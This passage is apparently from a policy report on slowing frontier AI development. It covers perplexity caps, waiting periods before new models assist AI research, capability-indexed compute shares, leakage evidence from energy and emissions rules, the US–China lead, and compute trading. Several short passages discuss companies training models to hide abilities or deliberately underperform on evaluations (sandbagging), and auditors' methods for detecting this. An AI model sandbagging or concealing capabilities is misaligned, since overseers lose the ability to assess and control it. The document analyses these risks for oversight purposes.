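A customer who rents several hundred chips through an intermediary may go uncounted, and better algorithms let those chips do more each year. Several proposals from late 2026 therefore limit the models themselves. A capability limit restricts how capable a model may be, or what people may do with a capable model, regardless of how much compute it took to make.

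A limit on capability has to bind the developer, wherever its chips are, because a trained model is a file of numbers that can be quickly copied to another site. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up two terabytes, which a 25 Gbit/s link, the kind in MIRI's definition of a cluster, can carry in about 11 minutes. If a rule forbade a developer's model at one site, the developer could run it at another the same day.

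The main argument for limiting capability is that compute explains only part of recent progress. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who calls a capability score "directionally much better than just compute" because much of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said a law could pace AI by limiting the compute that companies devote to capabilities, or by forbidding them to train and deploy models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards. He leans towards the second approach, with a regulator setting the levels.

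### Capping a score

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a score for this purpose. He argued that most techniques for improving AI draw on abilities a model gains in pre-training, when it learns to predict a very large body of data. He would therefore measure how well the model predicts.

To calculate the score, a tester takes text that the model has never seen and has it predict each token in turn. The tester records the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

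log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

This average is also called cross-entropy loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better. The table gives the values OpenAI published, as reported by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The perplexity column assumes the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

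| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

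Pachocki expects more transformative abilities in the last range, but does not know which, and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks that AI-led research could produce many advances in pre-training in quick succession as soon as 2027, outpacing improvements in monitoring methods.

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on a milestone they must reach before anyone passes it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Once developers reached the milestone, they could move to a further limit with its own conditions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that he did not settle on a milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

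OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), is that even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, could slip beyond human control. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, these should mainly concern people's ability to monitor the model.

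Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ, and would use it alongside other evaluations. UA.News points out that they don't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a government role or penalties, each company would measure its own models and enforce its own promise.

### Problems with the perplexity score

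Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties, quoted in Mint's *Explained*. One is that developers use different training data and tests, so their scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, and other companies have no comparable figures available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A rival that trained on less code of that kind would probably score worse on the sample, which would give it more room to advance under a cap.

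Lambert explains in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.76, the other could divide it into 900 longer tokens and score 0.84. Only the second would comply with a limit of 0.8. Testers can remove this effect by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's own figures don't correct for a new way of dividing text that the company adopted after GPT-4. He also suggests that each company begin by publishing the trend within its own family of models, which would be useful even if nobody could compare companies.

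Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would have little idea which abilities that limit allowed. thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

The score also doesn't measure capability gained after pre-training. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's own graph, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A cap set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed GPT-5.2. The graph falls steeply only from GPT-5.3 onwards, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has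 little held-out data.

Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It can't be zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. If the minimum is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error, but if it is 0.3, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability near the minimum, so with equally spaced limits, each step could be more dangerous than the last.

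Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied in December with *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They examined a simple version of the cap, in which companies stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They see problems with using the score to decide when to slow down, because it doesn't directly measure performance on real tasks and its lowest possible value is unknown, but they believe the case for slowing down now is already clear.

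Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. To stay within the cap, a company has to keep its model from scoring too well, which is easier than making it score well. For example, it could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could also train for a goal other than predicting the next token, or use data that worsens the score in ways that are hard to undo. To detect this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They concede that it may sometimes be unclear whether a change counts as cheating.

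They also expect an "overhang", the build-up of unused training methods that Lifland had warned about. A company that broke the limit could use them all at once. Limits on compute for research have a similar problem, because a company can quickly move its chips back to capabilities work. Pachocki's cap would create somewhat less overhang than a cap on general capability, because it lets companies keep improving models after pre-training.

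But that exemption could also defeat the purpose. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems despite the cap. They still favour the proposal, even without changes, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think the worst cheating would probably be discovered and could lead to a better standard. They would also add limits on progress in pre-training algorithms.

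### Waiting before a new model does AI research

A government could instead let companies train a better model but delay its use in building the next one. This would restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

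In his second essay, Amodei proposed that US law impose an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days before companies may use a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait considerably, and narrow exceptions would cover safety and compliance work. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training each new frontier model and may lengthen it later.

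In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer delay. Under its proposal, only AI systems that had finished training at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if companies abused them.

The table compares the three periods under simple assumptions. In the middle column, each model helps build the next and training takes no time, so the real number of generations would be lower. In the last column, the company finishes a new model every four months.

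| Wait | Most generations in a year | Share of the time when the newest model may not do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 11% |
| 60 days | 6 | 49% |
| 90 days | 4 | 74% |
| 9 months | 1 | 100% |

A 14-day wait would matter little to a company at the present pace of development, but more if development accelerated. If models arrived every month, it would keep the newest one out of research almost half the time. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the rule slows progress most in the scenario where progress is most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The group expects a wait to slow progress less while systems are still weak, and more later on, than minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would.

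To apply a fixed wait, companies need only the date when each model finished training, not a common score. Amodei's version requires some measurement, because someone must decide whether a new model is "significantly" more powerful. Auditors would also have to judge whether a task counts as AI research and whether it qualifies for an exemption. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice.

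Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, objects that Anthropic draws the line between capabilities and safety work for itself. The blogger makes a similar complaint about the company's other announcement that day, a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, because outsiders saw neither the original date nor the new one. The objection fairly describes a voluntary rule, but outsiders could check whether Anthropic follows it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's and could look for research done by a model still in its waiting period.

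Whether 90 days would be enough depends on how much safety work remains. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads Amodei as claiming that operational excellence and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks instead that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and that a domestic rule cannot provide them because the US lead over China is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

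### Adjusting compute shares by measured capability

The AI Futures Project also suggested a hybrid. A government would start by setting minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, then measure how fast models improve and change the shares if progress is too fast or too slow.

The group would use something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Their version would give more weight to risky abilities, such as automating AI research. Some of the tests should be private, so that companies can't train for them. The government or an independent evaluator would test models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.

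Small changes to the minimums could have large effects. The minimums of 70% and 25% leave developer A 10,000 chips for capabilities research. Raising the customers' minimum from 70% to 73% would leave it 4,000, a cut of 60%.

A regulator would also have to choose whose score sets the shares. If it used the highest score in the industry, developer B would lose research compute whenever A's models improved. If it used each company's own score, A would slow down while B caught up. Individual scores would also give each company more reason to have its models deliberately underperform (sandbagging). The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model on AI research tasks before testing it, and using AI systems to search the company's records for signs that it taught the model to hide its abilities.

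### Distillation, open release and later improvements

A model changes after its developer has tested it, and other people can learn from it or build on it. Each kind of limit handles this differently.

In distillation, the student model may learn to solve the same problems as its teacher without becoming equally good at predicting text, so a perplexity cap could underestimate the student's ability. A capability index would be more accurate because it is based on tests of what the student can do. Under the nine-month rule, the student's wait would begin when its training ended, and using a newer model to teach it would presumably count as prohibited AI research. None of these limits would stop a foreign developer not subject to them from learning from a model that an American company had released.

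Open release, in which a developer lets anyone download the model, creates a bigger problem because the developer can't recall the copies and auditors can't watch everyone who uses them. Someone who adds reasoning skills to a downloaded model can make it much more capable without changing its perplexity. A company outside the rule could also use the model for AI research on the day of release, while its developer was still waiting. An evaluator could keep testing the public version under a capability index, but the people who downloaded it have no compute share for the regulator to reduce. A capability limit therefore has to take effect before an open release.

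A similar gap exists for models that companies only rent out. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to make models available to the public before their developers may use them in research. It sees this as a benefit, since society would have time to respond to each model before that model speeds up development of the next.

Developers also keep improving models that have passed a test. They can train them further, let them reason for longer or give them better software tools. Further training might restart a waiting period if the rule treats the result as a new model, but better tools around an old model probably would not. Under the capability index, evaluators could repeat the test, as long as they used the improved tools. A perplexity score taken after pre-training would not reflect any of these improvements.

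### Why credits fit badly

Compute from different companies can be added together. Under a limit of 100,000 chips per developer, developers A and B may use 200,000 between them. If B uses 70,000 and sells its right to the other 30,000 to A, A can use 130,000, and the total stays at 200,000. A's largest project may grow, but the government still knows how much compute the two companies are using.

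Capability scores can't be meaningfully averaged or added this way. Suppose the limit allows no log-perplexity below 0.76, and A has trained a model that scores 0.72 while B's best scores 0.80. Their average, 0.76, meets the limit, but averaging doesn't make A's model any less capable. If A's model can break into a bank's computers, B's weaker model doesn't prevent that. Two models at 0.80 also don't count as one model beyond the limit, because the sum of their scores, 1.60, doesn't describe either model.

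A cap on total compute limits a sum, and trading leaves that sum unchanged. A capability limit applies to the maximum, so even the most capable model must stay within it. If developer A's model is over the limit, paying developer B not to train a more capable model leaves A's model just as far over.

Models can achieve more together than any of them could alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised this possibility with their example of hundreds of small models, each below a compute threshold. An official couldn't calculate the models' combined ability from their separate scores, so someone would have to test them as one system. The developer running that system would be responsible for the result.

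Trading waiting time would fail for the same reason. If A paid B to take over A's 90-day wait, B would wait 180 days and A could immediately use its new model to develop the next one. The total wait would be the same, but it would no longer slow A's cycle of self-improvement.

Compute shares tied to a capability index are a partial exception. Companies could trade the chip-hours, but not the scores that determine how many each may use. But an hour of research compute may produce more progress at a company with better models and algorithms. If a company sold 1,000 chip-hours to a more advanced one, capabilities could advance faster even though total compute stayed the same.

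Companies can usefully share safety methods. If B published a better way to monitor models, A might use it to meet Pachocki's milestone. A would still have to show that the method worked on its own model.

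## Leakage: where restricted development goes

A compute limit lowers the total only if the work it stops doesn't start again somewhere else. Leakage is a rise in the restricted activity outside a limit that the limit itself causes. Its size can be expressed as a ratio:

leakage ratio = rise outside the limit ÷ fall inside the limit

Suppose a government limits each facility to 80,000 H100-equivalents, so developer A has to cut its first site from 100,000 chips to 80,000. Over the next year, A's third site grows from 40,000 chips to 50,000. A had already planned to add 2,000 of those, so the limit caused the other 8,000. Developer B, which has room at its site, rents 2,000 of the chips A gave up. In total, 10,000 of the 20,000 chips cut from the first site reappear elsewhere. Leakage is therefore 50%, and the limit lowers the total by 10,000 chips instead of 20,000.

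If the government had instead limited A to 180,000 chips in total, A would still have had to cut 20,000 but could not have replaced them at its third site. Only B's 2,000 chips would count as leakage, and the ratio would be 10%.

Leakage is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the limit. An invented example can specify that A planned 2,000 chips, which makes the subtraction easy. In practice, good studies estimate what would have happened from similar firms that the rule didn't cover.

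### Which routes each limit closes

Restricted work can move to another site of the same developer, to another developer, to another country, or to methods that need less compute.

| Where the work goes | Limit per facility | Limit per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Another site of the same developer | Open, wherever a site has room under its limit | Closed, if the law counts every site and affiliate |
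| Another developer | Open | Open, up to the other developer's own limit |
| Another country | Open | Closed for the developer's own and rented chips abroad, if the law counts them; open for foreign developers |
| Methods that need less compute | Open | Open |

No government appears to have imposed a compute limit, so none has measured leakage from one. The closest evidence comes from limits on energy and pollution, where researchers have followed individual firms and plants for years.

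### China's limits on large energy users

In 2006 the Chinese government announced the Top 1,000 programme, which covered 1,008 industrial firms that together accounted for 47% of China's industrial energy use. Each had used energy equivalent to more than 180,000 tonnes of coal in 2004. The government wanted these firms to become more efficient, but efficiency was hard to monitor, so in practice officials gave each firm an energy quota. Outside auditors checked the firms every year, and the central government judged provincial leaders on whether they met their targets.

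*Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the regulated firms with other energy-intensive firms that came under a similar programme only in 2012. Energy use in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2006. Afterwards the regulated firms used 13–16% less energy relative to the others, because they produced less. The study found no improvement in efficiency, and its main estimate rules out a gain of more than 4%, compared with a government goal of 20%.

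They then used company registrations to find out who owned whom. The average regulated firm had 2.45 affiliates in the same narrow industry, each about 19.3% of its size. Once the programme began, these affiliates increased their output by 12.7% relative to similar independent firms, while the regulated firms' own output fell by 14.5%. That gives the leakage ratio within a group:

2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6.0% of the regulated firm's output

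6.0% ÷ 14.5% ≈ 41%

Affiliates in other lines of business did not grow, so a general boom among large groups is an unlikely explanation. The 41% refers to output. Chen and colleagues had energy data only for the larger affiliates, whose energy use rose by about 30%.

Some production went to competitors, as unregulated firms with no ties to the regulated ones increased their output by 7–8% on average. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the regulated firms cut their energy use by about 100 million tonnes of coal equivalent a year, while Chen and colleagues' model of the whole market puts the national saving at 48 million. The overall leakage ratio was therefore very roughly a half. It can't be more exact because the programme also helped the comparison firms grow, which distorts the 100 million figure.

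Chen and colleagues also modelled a quota for each group of companies instead of each firm, which is close to a limit per developer. It would have saved 10% more energy for the same rise in prices. The gain is small compared with the 41% of lost output that had moved to affiliates because, with the price rise held constant, it measures the benefit of letting each group make its cuts wherever they are cheapest. Applying the original percentage cut to every affiliate would have saved more energy and raised prices further. A group quota also leaves competitors free to expand. In the model of the actual programme, growth at unregulated groups cancelled a little under a fifth of the regulated groups' savings.

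Not every study finds leakage of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that French firms under the European Union's emissions trading system cut their energy use with no significant loss of production and no spillover to unregulated firms. They also cite a study in which multinational companies responded to environmental rules at home by investing more abroad.

### California's limit on emissions

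In 2013, California began to enforce a cap on greenhouse gas emissions from plants that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. Companies need an allowance for each tonne. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2021), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, followed 2,806 US plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015. They used financial data from before 2010 to separate companies that had difficulty raising money from those that didn't.

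Companies short of money cut emissions at their California plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. Emissions at those other plants rose by 29% relative to plants whose owners had no operations in California. Adjusting for trends in each industry reduces these figures to 28% and 18%. Companies with easy access to money showed no measurable response in either place.

Bartram and colleagues attribute the difference to spare capacity. At about $12 a tonne, the extra allowances cost the typical constrained company some $20 million, or 9% of its tax bill. A rich company could pay and keep producing as long as its California plant made a profit. A company short of money had to choose between plants, and it often had an underused one elsewhere that did similar work, so it could move production there without building anything. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated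 the test with Texas and then Louisiana in place of California.

The 33% and 29% can't be used to calculate the leakage ratio, because part of the 33% gap comes from the rise in other states. Total emissions are more informative, and they rose by as much as 21% among constrained companies. If the California rule caused that increase, the leakage ratio for these companies was above 100%.

### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

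In both studies, firms moved work to places that already had the equipment for it. An AI developer would find the move easier in one respect, because it can copy its code and data to another site within hours. It may also have more room at its other sites. The average Chinese firm's affiliates were together less than half its size, whereas developer A's second and third sites together match its first. If those two sites grew by the same 12.7%, they would make up for 88% of a 14.5% cut at the first.

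Scarcity both limits leakage and encourages it. Few chips stand idle, and a new site needs a power supply that can take years to arrange, so a developer can't shift work to half-empty data centres as the California companies shifted theirs to half-used plants. But chips are much easier to move than a refinery. If a limit forces A to remove 20,000 chips from one building, A can install them in any other that has space and power. And because chips are scarce, other companies will want any that A can't use. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle H100s would cost A about $1.75 billion a year in lost rent. Researchers may also leave a developer with too little compute for one that has plenty.

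Leakage to competitors might still be weaker for research than for steel. When a regulated steelmaker cuts production, its customers buy from other producers. A's capabilities research has no customers who would switch to B, although B could do more research with the chips and staff that A releases. If the limit also forced A to serve fewer customers, B would gain their business and could spend the revenue on more research.

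The muted response of California's richer companies is little reassurance that compute limits won't cause leakage, because those companies could buy allowances. A compute limit without trading gives a rich developer no such option, so China's quotas are the better comparison. Where a company's other sites have power and space, a limit per facility would probably cause at least as much leakage within the company as the Chinese quotas did. A limit per developer would prevent this, provided that it also covers spin-offs and affiliates. The Chinese programme dealt with part of this problem by continuing to apply a firm's target after any split.

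### If the United States slowed down

An American law could count the chips a US developer owns or rents abroad, but it couldn't bind a developer in China. Critics of a slowdown therefore usually object that Chinese companies would carry on at the same speed and eventually take the lead.

ChinaTalk disputes this in an analysis of what an American slowdown would do to Chinese AI. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. The shorter figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. Because American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, ChinaTalk estimates that the true gap is about two months longer.

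The longer figure is based on compute. Leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The think tank IFP calculated that this advantage should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, going by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It estimated that distillation from American models lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead.

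Distillation can be very effective. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind others. Chinese developers can also use techniques that American companies have already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, and some may steal secrets.

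A developer that relies on copying the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk applies this to two policies. Under one, American companies keep developing models but wait longer to release them. If they wait an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may stay the same or widen. This policy delays releases rather than research, but it suggests that the United States could test models for safety before release without losing its lead.

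The other policy restricts compute or the use of AI in research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase "a chunk of the US lead" but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. A rough calculation shows how the loss depends on the size of the cut. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, each is worth about three and a quarter months. The table applies this estimate to the imaginary company in Larsen and Dean's example, which starts with 66% of its compute in capabilities work. It assumes that every American developer makes the same change and no Chinese developer does.

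| Share left for capabilities research | Cut in research compute | Lead before any copying |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | None | 13 months |
| 33% | 2-fold | About 10 months |
| 15% | 4.4-fold | About 6 months |
| 5% | 13-fold | About 1 month |

If copying continued to recover half of the lead, a lead of about three months would remain under Larsen and Dean's 15% cap. The lead would almost disappear at the 5% that the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave. These figures come from a historical average and don't account for AI speeding up its own development, so they are useful mainly for comparing the policies.

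If American progress does speed up Chinese progress, leakage abroad measured in capability could be negative, because a slowdown in the United States could cause a smaller one in China. Leakage measured in compute could still be positive, since chips that American developers no longer buy may go to companies in other countries.

#### The case against relying on this

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's objection that a slowdown larger than the American lead would let unrestricted Chinese projects pull ahead. Copying can bring a follower up to the leader, but Chinese developers would also continue their own research. If American progress fell to half its present speed and Chinese progress didn't slow at all, a seven-month gap would close in 14 months. If Chinese developers could no longer gain from copying, and the relevant gap were 13.5 months, closing it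 would take 27 months. The actual time would probably fall between these figures, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned but find less to copy as they caught up. On either figure, a mild slowdown would eliminate the American lead if it lasted long enough.

Much of Chinese AI is also original. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times, and Chinese companies lead the world in research that makes models more efficient, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. ByteDance has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. Its founder reportedly argued that copying Claude, Anthropic's model, could close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. If other companies adopt the same policy, an American slowdown would restrain them less.

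American companies are trying to stop distillation themselves. Anthropic reports that new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk notes that resellers in China still offer access. Stopping distillation would widen the American lead, perhaps towards 13 months, but it would also weaken the argument that an American slowdown would slow China, since Chinese developers would already be working without data from American models.

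The 16-fold advantage in compute may not last either. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) points out that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a self-reliant chip industry and to get more from the chips they have. A slowdown of several years would give them time to do so.

Some people would reject any slowdown at the current size of the US lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* judges the gap to be even smaller, with a recent group of Chinese models scoring within a few percent of the leading American ones at release. The two measures may partly describe the same gap, since a few percentage points on a test can take months to gain. Qian asked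 people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the obstacle is more psychological than numerical, and expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulation unless Americans address their anxiety about losing a race to China.

The evidence indicates that a short or moderate American slowdown would probably slow Chinese developers somewhat and leave the United States ahead. It supports less confidence about a long slowdown, or one as severe as the 5% share, unless China agrees to a limit too.

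### Finding methods that need less compute

Restricted developers can also stay where they are and look for better algorithms, which neither a facility limit nor a developer limit forbids. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute this search requires. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 techniques used to pre-train two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the paper that introduced each technique to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

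He then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under two kinds of cap. An operation cap (he calls it a FLOP cap) limits the total computation someone may perform in a period, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips someone may own and use. Researchers could have developed about half of the techniques under an operation cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They could also have developed about half under a hardware cap of eight H100s, which is half the number MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep outside a declared site.

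The table lists five of the techniques. The last column converts the operations into running time on a single H100 at the rate assumed for developers A and B.

| Technique | What it does | Hardware, in H100s | Operations (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Divides text into tokens | 0.02 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 0.09 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
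| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the model stable | 0.15 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step by using memory better | 2.5 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training data structures over many chips | 50 | Negligible | Does not apply |

An operation cap would not have stopped the development of ZeRO, but a cap of eight H100s would have. Its developers needed many chips to test whether it worked at scale, though only briefly. Because the method doesn't change the mathematical result, they didn't need to train a whole model. A quarter of the catalogued techniques used a negligible number of operations. A hardware cap, however, doesn't limit how long researchers can run their chips. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month, eight times what the operation cap in Barnett's example allows.

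Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His data also suggest that developing new techniques is taking more compute. Among techniques that needed more than negligible computation, the operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, and hardware requirements roughly doubled. If those trends continue, the median technique in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Among techniques with more than negligible computation, the median will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, the total at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run.

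A thousand chips would still be a small part of what the 2026 proposals allow. Under a 15% cap, A would keep 30,000 chips for capabilities research, enough for 30 such projects at once, down from 128 before the cap. A could still test any typical idea, but it could test fewer at the same time. Barnett's count doesn't measure that effect, so a cap could slow progress more than his results imply.

Two other limitations bias the study in the same direction. It counts only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. It also gives every technique equal weight, although the half that needed more compute may have contributed more than half of the progress. But the researchers had no reason to limit their compute use, and under a cap they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. The catalogue also excludes techniques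 for reinforcement learning and other post-training, which have become much more important since.

Most of this progress would happen even without a limit, so it isn't leakage. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite weakens a fixed limit over time, but the limit doesn't cause it. Leakage is only the extra effort that goes into methods that use less compute because compute is restricted. Barnett considers such a shift plausible, and expects it to favour techniques that take few resources to develop and are most useful for models that need little compute to train. Those techniques would also help anyone with too few chips to fall under a limit.

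## Netting and trading of compute allowances

A single limit on a developer restricts its total compute as much as separate limits on its facilities that it may net against each other. Suppose a government wants to halve developer A's 200,000 chips, which are spread across three sites. It could halve each site, leaving 50,000, 30,000 and 20,000 chips, or limit the whole company to 100,000. A uses 100,000 chips either way, but under the single limit it can close its second and third sites and keep all 100,000 running at the first.

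| | First site | Second site | Third site | Total | Largest 90-day run in one building (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits, no netting | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Separate limits with netting, or one company limit | Up to 100,000 | A decides | A decides | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Netting leaves total compute unchanged but doubles the largest run A can fit in one building. The doubling matters less if A can link its sites well.

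Per-facility and per-developer limits match only if a developer's facility limits add up to its developer limit. If every facility has a limit of 100,000 chips, A's three facilities have a combined limit of 300,000, and a fourth would add another 100,000. Under that rule, netting would let A put all 200,000 of its chips in one facility.

Under a company-wide limit, the company also decides which teams get the compute. *Quota Marketplace* (2026) describes an internal market that Google uses to allocate several hundred thousand AI chips for training to teams across all its business units. These are a double-digit percentage of Google's fleet of such chips. No regulator limits this fleet, but the market shows that a large company can already reassign training compute by price on this scale.

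### The dispute over what counts as a source

The question of whether to allow netting came up in American air-pollution law more than 40 years ago. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required anyone building or modifying a "major stationary source" in an area with unhealthy air to get a permit and install the strictest available pollution controls. Congress did not specify whether a source was a single device, such as a boiler, or the whole plant.

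In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted both a plant and each piece of equipment in it as sources of pollution, so a new boiler could need a permit even if the plant's total emissions stayed the same. A year later the EPA let states treat the whole plant as one source, as if a bubble enclosed it. A plant could then install the boiler without this permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site by at least as much as the boiler added.

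The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the change. If every new device needed the strictest controls, the air would get cleaner as old equipment wore out. With netting, a company could close an old machine and use the reduction in emissions to avoid putting those controls on a new one. The EPA replied that the device-by-device rule discouraged companies from replacing dirty equipment. An appeals court sided with the group, but in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the bubble, finding the statute ambiguous and the EPA's reading reasonable. In 2024 the Court abandoned the case's famous rule that courts should defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, but left its Clean Air Act ruling in place.

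A compute law that didn't define "facility" would invite the same lawsuit. Critics could also raise much the same objection as the environmental group, because A could use the closure of a small, old site to justify expanding its largest one.

Federal netting rules let a plant offset an increase in emissions only with reductions made at around the same time. The plant must measure those reductions from what it actually emitted or what its permit allowed, whichever was lower. A plant with a permit for 100 tonnes that has only ever emitted 70 can't use the spare 30 to offset emissions from a new machine. This rule would greatly affect trades between developers A and B.

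### How trading between companies works

Trading extends netting to companies with different owners. A regulator sets a total for a period, for example enough allowances to run 200,000 chips for a year, and gives the allowances to companies or sells them at auction. During the year the companies buy and sell allowances, and the regulator monitors how much compute each company uses, which requires audited logs of the kind Larsen and Dean propose. At the end of the year each company surrenders one allowance for every unit of compute it used, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The penalty has to be well above the price of an allowance, or companies will pay it and ignore the limit.

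*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two common formulas for distributing free allowances. Under grandfathering, each company gets allowances for a fixed fraction of its past use. Under benchmarking, it gets a standard amount for each unit it currently produces, so a steelmaker that needs less than the standard amount per tonne has some left to sell. Benchmarking is more common in existing carbon markets. Governments mostly give carbon allowances away to limit leakage.

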